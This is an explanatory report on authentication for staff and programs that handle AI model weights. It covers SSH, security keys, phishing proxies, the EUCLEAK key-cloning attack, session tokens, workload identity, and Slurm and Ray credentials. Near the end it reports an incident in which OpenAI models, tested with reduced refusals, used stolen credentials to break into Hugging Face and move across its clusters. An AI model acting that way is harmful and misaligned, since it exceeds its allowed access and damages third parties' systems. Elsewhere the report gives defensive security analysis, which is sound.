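Commit means V has finished a run, apparently with P, on the data *x*. Running means P has taken part, apparently with V, on the same *x*. If *x* contains the nonce, the session and the action, this covers most of the goal. The tool then tries either to prove that the property holds in every possible sequence of events or to find an attack, which is a sequence in which it fails. No method can settle the question for every protocol, so a search may never end. ProVerif simplifies the problem to run faster, so it sometimes reports an attack that cannot happen.

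The method has worked well on published standards. In *Provably repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 standard for entity authentication*, Basin, Cremers and Meier found numerous weaknesses in an international standard for this kind of exchange. Some broke the most basic guarantees, and the paper gives machine-checked proofs for repaired versions. Researchers have also used Tamarin to find a flaw in SPDM, a protocol that chips use to identify themselves.

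A proof covers only what the analyst put into the model. Both tools normally assume that signatures cannot be forged and do not model how they are computed, so a protocol that passes can still expose a private key if *k* is repeated. The property proved may also be weaker than it looks. Wilson and colleagues note that an early proof for TLS 1.3, the current version, used a definition of authentication that did not itself exclude replay. They stress that this does not mean replay is possible, only that the proof had not ruled it out. The TLS 1.3 proofs missed the Selfie attack because, according to *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*, they had ignored keys that the two parties agreed on outside TLS.

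The code may also differ from the model. Paulson proved the security of a protocol that let any number of parties authenticate one another. To avoid American export controls on encryption, the real protocol combined its secrets with random-looking values using exclusive-or, a simple bitwise operation. Paulson had no way to reason about exclusive-or, so he modelled ordinary encryption instead. In the real protocol, any dishonest participant in a run could obtain every session key handed out in that run.

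## How staff log in with SSH keys and hardware security keys

An engineer who needs to read a checkpoint usually logs in twice, first to the company through a web browser and then to a command line on a cluster node with Secure Shell (SSH), the standard tool for controlling a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Both logins use signatures that cover more than a random number, but each ties its signature to something different.

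### An SSH login, step by step

SSH consists of three protocols, and the login uses the first two. The transport protocol encrypts the connection and proves the node's identity to the laptop, and the authentication protocol proves the engineer's identity to the node. The connection protocol then carries her commands. Ylonen and Lonvick specified the transport protocol in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Protocol* (2006) and the authentication protocol in a companion document, *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol*.

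Before the first login, an administrator adds the engineer's public key to the node's list. The node also has a key pair of its own, called the host key, and her laptop should already hold a trusted copy of the public half. Each login then goes as follows:

1. The laptop and the node exchange lists of the algorithms they support, each with 16 random bytes attached.
2. The laptop picks a secret random number *x* and sends *e* = *g*^*x* mod *p*. Here *g* and *p* are public numbers, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*.
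3. The node picks its own secret number *y* and computes *f* = *g*^*y* mod *p* and *K* = *e*^*y* mod *p*.
4. The node computes a hash *H* of both opening messages, its public host key, *e*, *f* and *K*. It signs *H* with its private host key and sends the laptop *f*, the public host key and the signature.
5. The laptop compares the host key with its trusted copy, computes *K* = *f*^*x* mod *p* and then *H*, and verifies the signature. Both sides derive their encryption keys from *K* and *H*.
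6. The laptop signs a message containing *H*, the user name, the requested service, the login method and the engineer's public key, and sends the signature.
7. The node looks for that public key on its list for that user, and verifies the signature against its own copy of *H*.

Steps 2 to 5 are a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which gives both sides the same *K* without either sending it. For example, take *p* = 23, *g* = 2, *x* = 6 and *y* = 9. The laptop sends 18, the node sends 6, and both compute *K* = 12. An eavesdropper sees only the 18 and the 6. When *p* has hundreds of digits, there is no practical way to compute *K* from the two numbers sent on an ordinary computer. Newer versions of SSH use different mathematics here, but the steps fit together in the same way.

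*H* is the session identifier. The node never sends a separate challenge, because *H* already depends on the random bytes and the value *f* that the node chose for this connection. A signature recorded in an earlier session covers that session's *H*, so it fails in a new one. *H* also depends on the laptop's random values, so a dishonest server cannot choose what the engineer signs.

This also stops the relay attack through the company wiki. If she logs in to the wiki's server over SSH and an attacker there passes her signature on to the storage node, the node rejects it. The two connections have different host keys and values of *K*, so they have different session identifiers.

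People often accept the host key at step 5 without checking it. Ylonen and Lonvick let the laptop accept a host key it has never seen, but they warn that this makes the protocol insecure against an active attacker. An attacker between the laptop and the node could then offer their own host key and pose as the node. They could not log in to the real node as the engineer, because her signature would cover the wrong *H*. But they would see everything she typed, including passwords, and could show her false results.

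The SSH key's signature authenticates only the login. Once logged in, a staff member can run any command her account allows, including copying a checkpoint, without signing again. The private key is often just a file on her laptop, and the node cannot check whether a passphrase protects it. If malware copies the file and captures any passphrase, an attacker can log in from any machine that can reach the node.

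### How agent forwarding reopens a path

Clusters often don't accept connections directly from a laptop. The engineer connects first to a gateway and from there to a node, and both connections need her signature. Storing her private key on the gateway would be dangerous, so many engineers use ssh-agent, a program on the laptop that holds private keys and signs on request. With agent forwarding, the gateway can send signing requests back to the laptop.

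Anyone who controls the gateway can then send such requests as well. Miller (2022), in *SSH agent restriction*, wrote that attackers frequently exploit this. Miller works on OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH. The attack is short:

1. The attacker, on the gateway, opens a connection to the weights node and claims to be the engineer.
2. This connection has its own session identifier, *H*₂.
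3. The attacker asks the forwarded agent to sign a login message containing *H*₂.
4. The agent signs it, and the node admits the attacker.

The session identifier doesn't stop the attacker here, because the signature covers the session the attacker wants to open. The private key never leaves the laptop, so the attacker can't log in again after the engineer disconnects, although sessions already open may continue.

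Users can set the agent to ask for confirmation before each signature. Miller considered this fairly easy to get around, because the pop-up did not show which server the signature was for. An attacker can send a request when the user is expecting to approve one of her own.

OpenSSH 8.9, released in 2022, lets her limit where a key works. When she loads a key, she can allow it to log in to the gateway directly, and to the weights node only through the gateway. To enforce this, the agent needs the destination of each request, which it can't get from *H* because *H* is only a hash. The developers made two changes to supply it. At the start of each connection, the SSH program on the laptop now sends the agent the server's host key and the session identifier, with the server's signature on that identifier as evidence. The login message also includes the destination's host key in readable form.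 Without the second change, an attacker who had stolen the host key of one permitted server could use it to sign the session identifier of a different server and mislead the agent about the destination.

An attacker on the gateway can still use the key for any login that the rule allows through the gateway, including logins to the weights node. Miller advises treating each rule as a delegation to the gateway, only slightly more trustworthy than the gateway itself. The attacker can also make the route look longer than it was, but cannot fake the final destination. For something as valuable as weights, it is safer to avoid forwarding. With SSH's ProxyJump option, the laptop makes the second SSH connection itself and the gateway only passes on encrypted traffic. The laptop and the node then share a session identifier directly, and the gateway has no agent to send requests to.

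### What a security key signs

For the browser login, the engineer plugs in a security key or taps it against her phone. This exchange follows two related standards, FIDO2 and WebAuthn. *Web Authentication*, from the web standards body W3C, defines the part that browsers implement. When the engineer registers her key with the site that checks the login (the "relying party"), the key generates a new key pair for that site alone and gives the site the public half. People call such a credential a passkey. Passkeys can also be stored on a phone or computer, and cloud services copy many of those to the owner's other devices.

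At login, the site sends the browser a challenge and its own name. The browser checks that the page making the request really belongs to that name, then passes the name and a hash of the request details to the key. The key finds the private key for that name, waits for a touch, and signs. The answer contains these fields:

| Field | Who fills it in | What the site checks |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Browser | That this is a login, and not the registration of a new key |
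| Challenge | Browser, copied from the site's request | That it matches the one the site has just sent |
| Origin | Browser | That the address of the page making the request is the site's own |
| Hash of the relying party's name | Security key | That it is the hash of the site's own name |
| Flags | Security key | That somebody touched the key and, if the site asks for it, that the key checked a PIN or fingerprint |
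| Counter | Security key | That the number is higher than at the last login |
| Signature | Security key | That it fits the fields above and the stored public key |

The browser hashes the first three fields together, and the key signs

*s* = Sign(*sk*, hash of site name ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ hash of type, challenge and origin)

where ‖ means that one field follows the other. Without optional extensions, the four parts always take up 32, 1, 4 and 32 bytes, so an attacker cannot shift a byte from one field to the next.

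The counter helps reveal cloned keys. If a thief clones a key and logs in with the clone, the engineer's own key will later report a count that is too low. Each site decides whether to refuse such a login. Many passkeys that sync between devices always report zero, so the check doesn't work for them.

Unlike an SSH signature, a WebAuthn signature does not cover the session. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the American government's rules for logins, describe two ways to protect a login against fake sites. Channel binding, which SSH uses, ties the signature to one encrypted connection, while verifier name binding, which WebAuthn uses, ties it to the site's name. NIST accepts both but considers channel binding more secure, because name binding depends on the certificates that prove which server owns a web address. An attacker who had a false certificate for the company's login page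 and could redirect the engineer's traffic could relay her WebAuthn login. Few attackers can do that, though states might be able to.

WebAuthn once had an optional field for tying the login to the connection through Token Binding. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the FIDO standards, told NIST that most major browser makers had withdrawn support for it. The most recent version of WebAuthn also lets one passkey work on a limited set of related domains, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. This is convenient for a company with several web addresses, but an attacker who takes over any one of them can request a genuine login.

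A security key can also hold an SSH key, which combines the two kinds of binding. According to OpenSSH's protocol notes, the key signs the hash of an application name, the flags, the counter and a hash of the SSH login message, which contains the session identifier. Malware cannot copy the key as a file, and the node can require a touch. According to FreeBSD's ssh-agent manual, the agent by default refuses to sign with a security key if the request could be a website login. This prevents an attacker on the gateway from also using a forwarded agent to sign in to web services.

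### A phishing proxy against a one-time code and a security key

Many companies use six-digit codes from a phone app as a second login step. Each code is valid for about 30 seconds and the site accepts it once, so a recorded code is useless later. An attacker who is present during the login can still use it. Suppose the real login page is at login.lab.example, and the attacker runs a lookalike at lab-login.example that passes everything on to the real site and back:

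1. The engineer follows a link in a convincing message and lands on the lookalike.
2. She types her password. The proxy enters it on the real site, which asks for a code.
3. She reads the code from her phone and types it in. The proxy enters that too, a second or two later.
4. The real site sees a correct password and a fresh code, and opens a session for the proxy.

A code can be fresh and correct even when the user types it into a phishing site, so NIST does not count any method as phishing-resistant if the user has to copy a code by hand.

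With a security key, the attack starts in the same way, and the proxy can pick up a genuine challenge from the real site. It then has to get that challenge signed:

1. If the lookalike page asks the browser for a login to login.lab.example, the browser refuses, because the page's address does not belong to that name.
2. If the page asks for a login to lab-login.example, the security key finds no private key for that name and cannot answer.
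3. If the engineer had at some point registered her key with the lookalike, the key would sign, but with a different private key and with the wrong name and origin in the message. The real site would reject the answer.

The attack fails even if the engineer believes the phishing page is real. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires protection "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

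### Evidence from the field

Google began requiring security keys for all staff in early 2017. In July 2018, the company told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since the requirement began. This was Google's own count of reported or confirmed takeovers, with no comparison group, and Google gave no figure for earlier years.

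A 2019 study by Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego examined over 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts. Codes sent by text message stopped every automated attack, 96% of bulk phishing attempts and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Prompts on the user's own phone stopped 100%, 99% and 90% of these attacks, respectively. No users who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. These users had chosen the keys themselves and were probably more careful than most, so this result may slightly overstate the protection keys provide. Text-message codes were weakest against targeted attacks, which are the kind that attackers seeking model weights would use.

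Later figures mostly measure adoption. Biometric Update's *Yubico touts proven security protection for OpenAI trusted access program* (2026) reported that Amazon had 465 million customers with passkeys by early 2026 and found that they sign in six times faster than with a password. The figures don't cover phishing, but speed matters for staff who log in several times a day.

### The NIST levels

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, grades logins by authentication assurance level (AAL). NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets out the requirements:

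| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One is enough | Two | Two, one of them a cryptographic key in protected hardware |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | The site must offer it | Required |
| Replay resistance | Not required | Required | Required |
| Deliberate action, such as a touch | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Private key that can leave the device | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
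| New login needed | After 30 days (recommended) | After 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity (both recommended) | After 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes without activity (recommended) |

A site can meet AAL2 and still let users log in with a password and a six-digit code, as long as it also offers a phishing-resistant option. Users who choose the code remain vulnerable to a phishing proxy. Federal agencies must require phishing-resistant logins from their staff, contractors and partners. AAL3 rules out passkeys that sync between devices, because the private key must stay in hardware and syncing lets a cloud service copy it.

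The rules are for government systems, and AI companies are free to adopt them. AAL3 fits staff access to weights best. It requires public-key cryptography, which rules out secret keys that the login server also holds.

### What AI developers do

In *Foundational Security Practices*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. It also advises against credentials that never expire and suggests extra checks, such as security keys, for the most sensitive parts of a network. The document draws on member companies' publications and talks with their security experts, but it doesn't show how many members follow all of these practices. RAND's benchmark is more specific and includes hardware security keys for sensitive work with weights as early as SL2.

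OpenAI uses YubiKeys, a brand of security key, to protect its staff and infrastructure, according to the FIDO Alliance. Yubico, which sells the keys, says the same in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Neither source identifies which internal systems require them.

Much more is public about the rules for some of OpenAI's customers. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak Access, gives vetted security researchers models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, announced a stricter login setting that individual members would have to turn on from 1 June. The setting allowed passkeys stored on a phone or computer. OpenAI then required a passkey in physical hardware from 1 September, though existing individual members have until 1 October 2026 to comply,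 according to its help page.

The security key must be a model with current FIDO2 certification, must not allow its private key to be copied off the device, and must identify its model in a signed statement, called an attestation, when the user registers it. OpenAI needs the attestation to distinguish a real hardware key from software that imitates one, because a login signature alone cannot show the difference. OpenAI also rejects the TrustKey T110 and T120. Organizations can instead confirm that their own company login is phishing-resistant.

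Members also verify their identity with a government ID. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the ID check helps OpenAI decide whom to admit, and the hardware key keeps others out of the account afterwards. A member who doesn't comply goes back to ordinary access.

These measures protect accounts, but they don't directly protect weights. A researcher in the programme receives the model's answers and has no access to its weights, so someone who stole the account would only get a more permissive model until OpenAI closed the account. Staff logins are closer to the weights, but a security key guards only the login, not other routes to the weights through programs, chips and disks.

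### Fallbacks, recovery and the help desk

A phishing proxy can bypass a security key if the site also accepts a weaker login method. The lookalike page can display an error saying the key isn't working and ask for a code instead. An SSH server that accepts passwords as well as keys has the same weakness. The site has to remove the weaker methods, because adding a stronger one doesn't protect a user who has been fooled into using a weaker one.

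According to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, turning on this setting disables passwords, codes sent by text message or email, and account recovery by email. Users need at least two secure login methods, one of which must work across devices, and a set of single-use recovery keys. After someone enters a valid recovery key, the account stays locked for another 48 hours. This delay should give the real owner time to notice an intruder, though the page describes it only as a security measure. OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the password or add a login method, so an attacker cannot get in by persuading them to do so. A user who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

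Engineers lose keys, and someone in the company has to be able to issue new ones, so an attacker can phone the help desk and pose as an engineer who has lost hers. If the help desk checks only a date of birth or an employee number, an attacker who knows it can get a working key. A company can require a video call with the engineer's manager or a visit in person, and can restrict a new key to ordinary systems for a few days before it gives access to the weights. These checks are slow, so they are hard to enforce when a training run is failing at night and the one person who can fix it is locked out.

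Adding a key needs the same care as replacing one. If staff can register a new security key after logging in with only a password and a code, an attacker who has phished the code can register their own key and use phishing-resistant credentials from then on. Critics argue that the 2025 NIST rules permit this in some cases, because someone logged in at a lower assurance level can add a key for a higher one. For access to weights, a company can require staff to use an existing hardware key before registering another.

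### Cloning a key: EUCLEAK

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab showed that private keys could be copied from millions of the security keys then in use, which are designed to prevent this. His attack, EUCLEAK, worked on the YubiKey 5 series, which many large technology companies give their employees.

The Infineon chip in these keys signs with ECDSA, so anyone who learns the secret random number *k* behind a single signature can compute the private key. To sign, the chip has to divide by *k*, and it did so with the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose steps take more or less time depending on the numbers. Roche, in *EUCLEAK*, measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed and worked out *k* from the timing.

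Infineon had tried to prevent this by first multiplying *k* by a random mask, so the measurement revealed only the masked value. But the mask was just 32 bits long, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. An attacker's computer can quickly divide the masked value by each possible mask and check the resulting candidate for *k* against the public part of the signature. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, according to SC Media.

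The YubiKey cloning attack requires physical access to the key and expensive equipment, according to GCVE's vulnerability record *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024). The attacker may also need the victim's user name, PIN or password, and the flaw received a medium severity score of 4.9 out of 10, according to heise's *Yubikey cloning attack*. The risk is therefore minor for most people, but it is more serious for an engineer with access to weights, because attackers in RAND's OC4 category have trained people for physical operations. They could take a key from a hotel room, copy it and return it before the engineer noticed. If the login server checks the key's counter, it could detect the copy at the engineer's next login, but the attacker would already have had access.

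Infineon confirmed a fix in July 2024, and Yubico replaced Infineon's cryptographic code with its own. Keys with firmware 5.7 or later are safe from the attack, but owners cannot update the firmware on a YubiKey, so a company has to find and replace its older keys. The security firm NCC Group later reproduced the attack at a client's request (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). The flaw also affected versions before 2.4.0 of the YubiHSM 2, a small device that holds keys for servers. Roche believed that all Infineon security chips running the same code were vulnerable, including those that identify computers, though he had not tested the attack on them.

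### A compromised laptop

Infecting an engineer's laptop with malware is easier than cloning their security key, and an attacker can do it remotely. The key receives only the site's name and a hash, and it has no screen to show the engineer what it is signing. An uncompromised browser fills in the correct origin, but malware that controls the browser can fill in any origin, so it can get a valid signature on a genuine challenge from the company's login page.

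Requiring a touch slows the attacker down. NIST requires a deliberate action at AAL3 to make it harder for malware to use a key without its owner's knowledge. Each touch allows one signature, so malware can't log in a hundred times overnight. But it can wait until the key's owner starts a login, display the usual prompt and use her touch for the attacker's login. Her own login then appears to fail, and she taps the key again. Miller likewise argues that SSH touch requests are about as easy to phish as pop-ups.

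Companies can reduce the risk by allowing access to weights only from laptops they manage and check. The SL5 draft goes further and rules out ordinary laptops for this work. A better security key wouldn't help much, because malware can also wait for the engineer to log in and then use her open session, which requires no further signature.

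## What protects access after login: sessions, tokens and machine credentials

After the engineer touches her security key to log in, the login service issues a token so that she doesn't have to touch the key again for every file she opens. The token is a string of characters that her browser or program sends with later requests. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief who copies one can use it without answering a challenge.

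### From the login to the file

The engineer's request for the checkpoint might go like this:

1. She logs in to the company's login service with her security key. The service sets a session cookie, a small piece of data that her browser returns with each later request.
2. Her command-line program needs a token for the storage service, so it opens the login page in her browser. The browser sends the cookie, and the login service issues the token without asking for another touch.
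3. The program sends the storage service a request for the checkpoint, with the token attached.
4. The storage service checks the login service's signature on the token, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the engineer's permissions. It then sends the encrypted file.
5. The program obtains a second token in the same way and exchanges it at the key management service for the decryption key.

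Only step 1 involves a challenge. The signature in step 4 shows who issued the token, but not who is sending it. If malware copies the cookie after step 1, an attacker can carry out all the later steps from another computer. If it copies only the token from step 3, the attacker can get the encrypted file but not the key.

Access tokens often expire after an hour, which is long enough to copy a 2-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit connection (about 27 minutes). Many programs also keep a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens for days or weeks, and a thief can copy that too.

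In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026), Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger of Google describe how malware such as LummaC2 collects cookies from infected computers, and how thieves bundle and sell the access. They argue that software alone cannot reliably prevent the theft on any operating system, because malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies.

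### Tying a token to a key

The usual fix is proof of possession. When the login service issues a token, it includes a fingerprint of a public key, and the storage service accepts the token only from a client that can sign with the matching private key. Mutual TLS and DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) both work this way. With device-bound session credentials, the cookie is still a bearer token, but it expires within minutes and the browser must sign with a private key to get a new one.

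| | What the client signs | How often | Value of a copied token on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bearer token | Nothing | Never | Full access until it expires |
| Mutual TLS | A hash of the messages that open the connection | Once per connection | None |
| DPoP | The type and address of the request, the time and a hash of the token | Every request | None without a fresh signature |
| Device-bound session credentials | A challenge from the site | Each time the cookie expires | Full access for the few minutes until the cookie expires |

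In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also has a certificate and signs the opening messages, much as the laptop does in an SSH login. The client doesn't have to sign again on that connection.

If the client's private key is an ordinary file, a thief who can run code on the machine can copy it along with the token. A security chip can keep the key from leaving the machine, but the thief can still use the chip to sign. The chip signs only a hash, so it can't check which computer opened the connection. The thief can open a connection from another computer, use the victim's chip to sign for it, and keep using that connection after the company has cleaned the victim's machine. Servers can limit this by closing connections after a fixed time.

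Mutual TLS is also awkward in large companies, where a shared front server often ends the encrypted connection and forwards the request. The storage service then has to trust the front server to report correctly which certificate the client used.

DPoP, an internet standard since 2023, avoids this by attaching the signature to the request. The client computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, random ID, method, address, time, hash of token, *N*)

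The method is the type of request, such as reading or writing, so a proof for reading a file can't authorize overwriting it. *N* is an optional nonce from the server. The signature doesn't cover the connection, the contents of the request, or anything after a question mark in the address. If the storage service puts file names there, a proof for one checkpoint also works for another. A thief who intercepts a token and its proof can reuse them until the server considers the proof too old, unless the server remembers the random IDs of proofs it has seen.

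A thief who can run code on the machine can also have the key sign proofs dated in the future and use them after losing access. The optional nonce prevents this because the thief can't predict its future values.

### Device-bound session credentials

Neither mutual TLS nor DPoP is much help with ordinary browser cookies. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a working draft whose editors work at Google, describes a method for these:

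1. After the login, the site asks the browser to register a key. The browser creates a key pair, if possible inside the computer's security chip, and sends the site the public half.
2. The site sets a cookie that lasts, say, ten minutes.
3. When the cookie has expired, the browser holds back the next request and contacts a refresh address on the site.
4. The browser signs the site's challenge with the private key, and the site issues a new cookie.

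Website owners have to add the registration and refresh addresses, but the rest of the site can keep using cookies as before. They can also choose the cookie's lifetime. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen cookie, but the browser has to wait more often for the security chip, which can be slow.

As with mutual TLS and DPoP, malware on the engineer's laptop can still use her session for as long as it stays there. W3C lists this as something the method does not try to prevent. The method is meant to force the attacker to work from the infected laptop, where the company is more likely to notice.

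Malware present at registration can register its own key and take it off the device. This is a particular problem in companies with a single login for all services. If an engineer logs in in the morning and malware infects her laptop at noon, the malware can open a service she hasn't used that day. The login service will authenticate her without requiring a touch because she is already logged in, and the malware can then register its own key with the new service. In the W3C draft, the new service prevents this by accepting only the key that the browser registered with the login service that morning. Ackerman and colleagues listed this feature as still in development in April 2026.

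The basic method became available in Chrome 146 on Windows that month. On 28 May, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that the method was now on by default for users of Google Workspace, its office software. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in theft of the sessions it protects, but give no figure.

### METR's stolen key

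A training job that saves a checkpoint overnight can't rely on someone being there to touch a security key. The simplest alternative is an API key, a long random string that a program keeps in a file or a setting and sends with every request. API keys are bearer tokens, and many have no expiry date.

In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *How we protect confidential information* that its central login service accepted only FIDO2 authentication and that most services also required a preapproved device. A month later, attackers stole an API key. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server used to run AI agents, and a fault in the researcher's application had silently switched off its login check (METR, 2026). The attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer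 had given METR for free.

The strict login rules didn't apply to the stolen key, because the model developer's service accepts a valid key from anyone. METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were also used to running huge evaluations and seeing spurious error messages, so the extra use did not stand out. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, shortened the lifetimes of its credentials and tightened its rules on storing credentials outside its own systems.

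The key gave access only to public models. METR also holds keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards, but it gives those keys to fewer staff, and this researcher had none. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Identities for programs

Workload identity replaces the stored key with a credential that the cluster issues based on what a program is and where it runs. The program receives a new credential about every hour, and nobody has to copy a secret into a file.

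Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a cluster, gives programs service-account tokens. The cluster's control server signs each token, which lists the account, the intended recipient and an expiry time. Software on the node fetches a replacement before the token expires, usually about once an hour. To avoid breaking old programs, the control server by default makes the tokens it issues automatically last for up to a year, even though the node replaces them much sooner. The control server refuses a token once the program's container is gone, but an outside storage service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires.

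Service-account tokens are still bearer tokens. SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs, also allows certificates, which a program can use for mutual TLS. In SPIRE, the best-known software for it, the training job gets its certificate as follows:

1. An agent on each node proves to a central server which node it is running on.
2. The job asks the agent on its own node for an identity, without presenting any credential.
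3. The agent asks the operating system which process is calling, and checks details such as its user account and container image.
4. If they match an entry that an administrator has registered for that node, the job receives a private key and a certificate, which is valid for an hour by default.
5. The job connects to the storage service by mutual TLS, and the service looks up the name in the certificate on its access list.

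Malicious code inside the job can obtain the same certificate, because the operating system treats it as part of the job. An attacker with administrator (root) rights on the node can impersonate every program registered there, but can't get certificates for programs registered only on other nodes.

Short lifetimes also reduce the need to revoke certificates, since a stolen one soon stops working, but they require the issuing server to be available all the time. If 10,000 nodes run four programs each and renew one-hour certificates every half hour, the server issues about 22 certificates a second, which is a light load. But if it fails, the first certificates expire half an hour later and all of them within an hour, and programs can no longer open new connections. Companies can also use short-lived certificates for SSH. Each node trusts a company authority that certifies an engineer's key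 for, say, eight hours, so administrators don't have to maintain a list of keys on every node.

All of this depends on step 1, in which the agent has no earlier credential to rely on. An administrator can generate a random single-use code and copy it to the new node. This is simple, but anyone who intercepts the code can use it first. On a rented cloud server, the cloud provider can sign a document that identifies the machine. Amazon's document contains no nonce, so SPIRE accepts each machine's document only once. An attacker who submits it first gets in, but the real node's attempt then fails, which should alert somebody. In a company's own building, a security chip on the node can answer a challenge with a key that never leaves the chip.

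### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people. In July 2026 an intruder took over one of its nodes, collected cloud and cluster credentials there and moved into several other internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder was a group of OpenAI models. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that it had been testing their hacking abilities with some of their refusals reduced, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The models had also used stolen credentials, among other means, to get into Hugging Face's servers initially, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*.

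Credentials like these are genuine, so a cluster that checks only whether they are valid will accept them. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give their lifetimes. Shorter lifetimes would have forced the models to keep collecting new credentials, which an intruder can do as long as it controls the node. If the keys had been held in security chips, the models could have connected only with the help of a machine they controlled, and defenders would have had one place to cut them off. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes and revoked the affected credentials. Both steps were necessary, because an intruder can keep using copied credentials after losing the node, or collect new ones if the node stays infected.

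### Slurm and its shared key

Many training clusters use Slurm, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to nodes. When a user submits a job, other machines have to know whose job it is. Slurm usually leaves this to a small service called MUNGE, which runs on every machine:

1. The user's program asks the local MUNGE service for a credential. The service learns the user's identity from the operating system, so the program can't lie about it.
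2. The service puts the user's identity and the current time into the credential, adds a MAC computed with a key that the whole cluster shares, and encrypts the result.
3. The program sends the credential to another machine with its request.
4. The MUNGE service on that machine checks the MAC, then whether the recipient may read this credential, then its age, and finally whether it has read the same credential before.

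MUNGE relies on timestamps rather than a challenge. According to the MUNGE manual, credentials last five minutes by default and an hour at most, and all the machines' clocks must agree to within the credential's lifetime. Each machine records only the credentials it has read itself, so an attacker who intercepts one on a cluster of a thousand machines could present it once to each of the others before it expires. A program can prevent this by including the destination address in the credential, as the MUNGE overview suggests. Slurm includes a hash of the request, so an attacker can't attach a stolen credential to a different command.

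The shared key is a bigger weakness, because anyone with root access on any node can read it and create credentials for every user on the cluster.

In February 2026, a flaw made this possible even without root rights. Dunlap (2026) explained in *CVE-2026-25506* that a local user could send the MUNGE service a malformed message, make it leak key material, and then impersonate anyone. The flaw affected every version from 0.5 to 0.5.17. Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, fixed it in 0.5.18 and knew of no attacks that had used it. Wickberg (2026) told Slurm users in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* to treat the flaw as if it gave any local user root rights.

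The two developers disagreed about whether to replace the key. Dunlap advised sites to install the update and then replace the key during a maintenance period. Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, recommended against replacing it if sites updated promptly, because there is no safe way to do so while the cluster is running. Stopping thousands of accelerators is expensive, and his advice is reasonable for a university cluster. But the update does not stop somebody who has already copied the key from using it, so a cluster that holds valuable weights should replace the key.

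Slurm has had its own replacement for MUNGE since version 23.11, and the February flaw did not affect it. Like MUNGE, it uses a key that all machines share. Since version 24.05 it can hold several keys at once, each with an optional expiry date, so administrators can change keys without restarting the whole cluster, according to Slurm's *Authentication Plugins*. They can't safely switch from MUNGE to the replacement while jobs are running.

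Programs outside the cluster can use signed web tokens, which last 30 minutes by default. Slurm's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* warns that anyone who can create these tokens has the power of root on the whole cluster. If a company lets its login service sign them, an attacker who takes over that service also controls the cluster.

Sound credentials don't help if a program doesn't check them. In September 2026, Wickberg announced in *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available* the fix for a command that copies files to a job's nodes, which had skipped the credential check for one type of file. Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* explains that a user could falsely claim membership of other groups and write files to places normally closed to them. On a training cluster, that could let an ordinary user tamper with another team's files.

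### Ray's late arrival at authentication

Ray, a system that spreads Python programs over many machines, is common in data preparation and reinforcement learning. For years it had no authentication, so anyone who could reach a Ray cluster could run code on it. Its developers expected companies to run it inside a network already closed to outsiders.

Ray version 2.52.0, from November 2025, introduced token authentication but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gave this default a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The organisation that numbers software flaws later withdrew the entry because, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. That is a fair reading of the rules, but exposed clusters that kept the default still had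 no token authentication.

Ray's developers have since moved towards the critics' position. Version 2.59 turned token authentication on by default for clusters on a single machine, but if a user starts the main node by hand without creating a token, it still runs unprotected and Ray only prints a warning. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. From that version on, the main node will not start without a token unless the user has explicitly disabled authentication, according to the Ray documentation.

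Ray's *Token Authentication* describes the scheme as "static bearer token authentication". Every machine and user of a cluster has the same token, so the token doesn't identify which engineer submitted a job. According to the stable Ray documentation, the token never expires, Ray stores it in plain text, and it travels in plain text unless the administrator adds encryption. MUNGE never sends its key over the network, and its credentials identify a user and soon expire.

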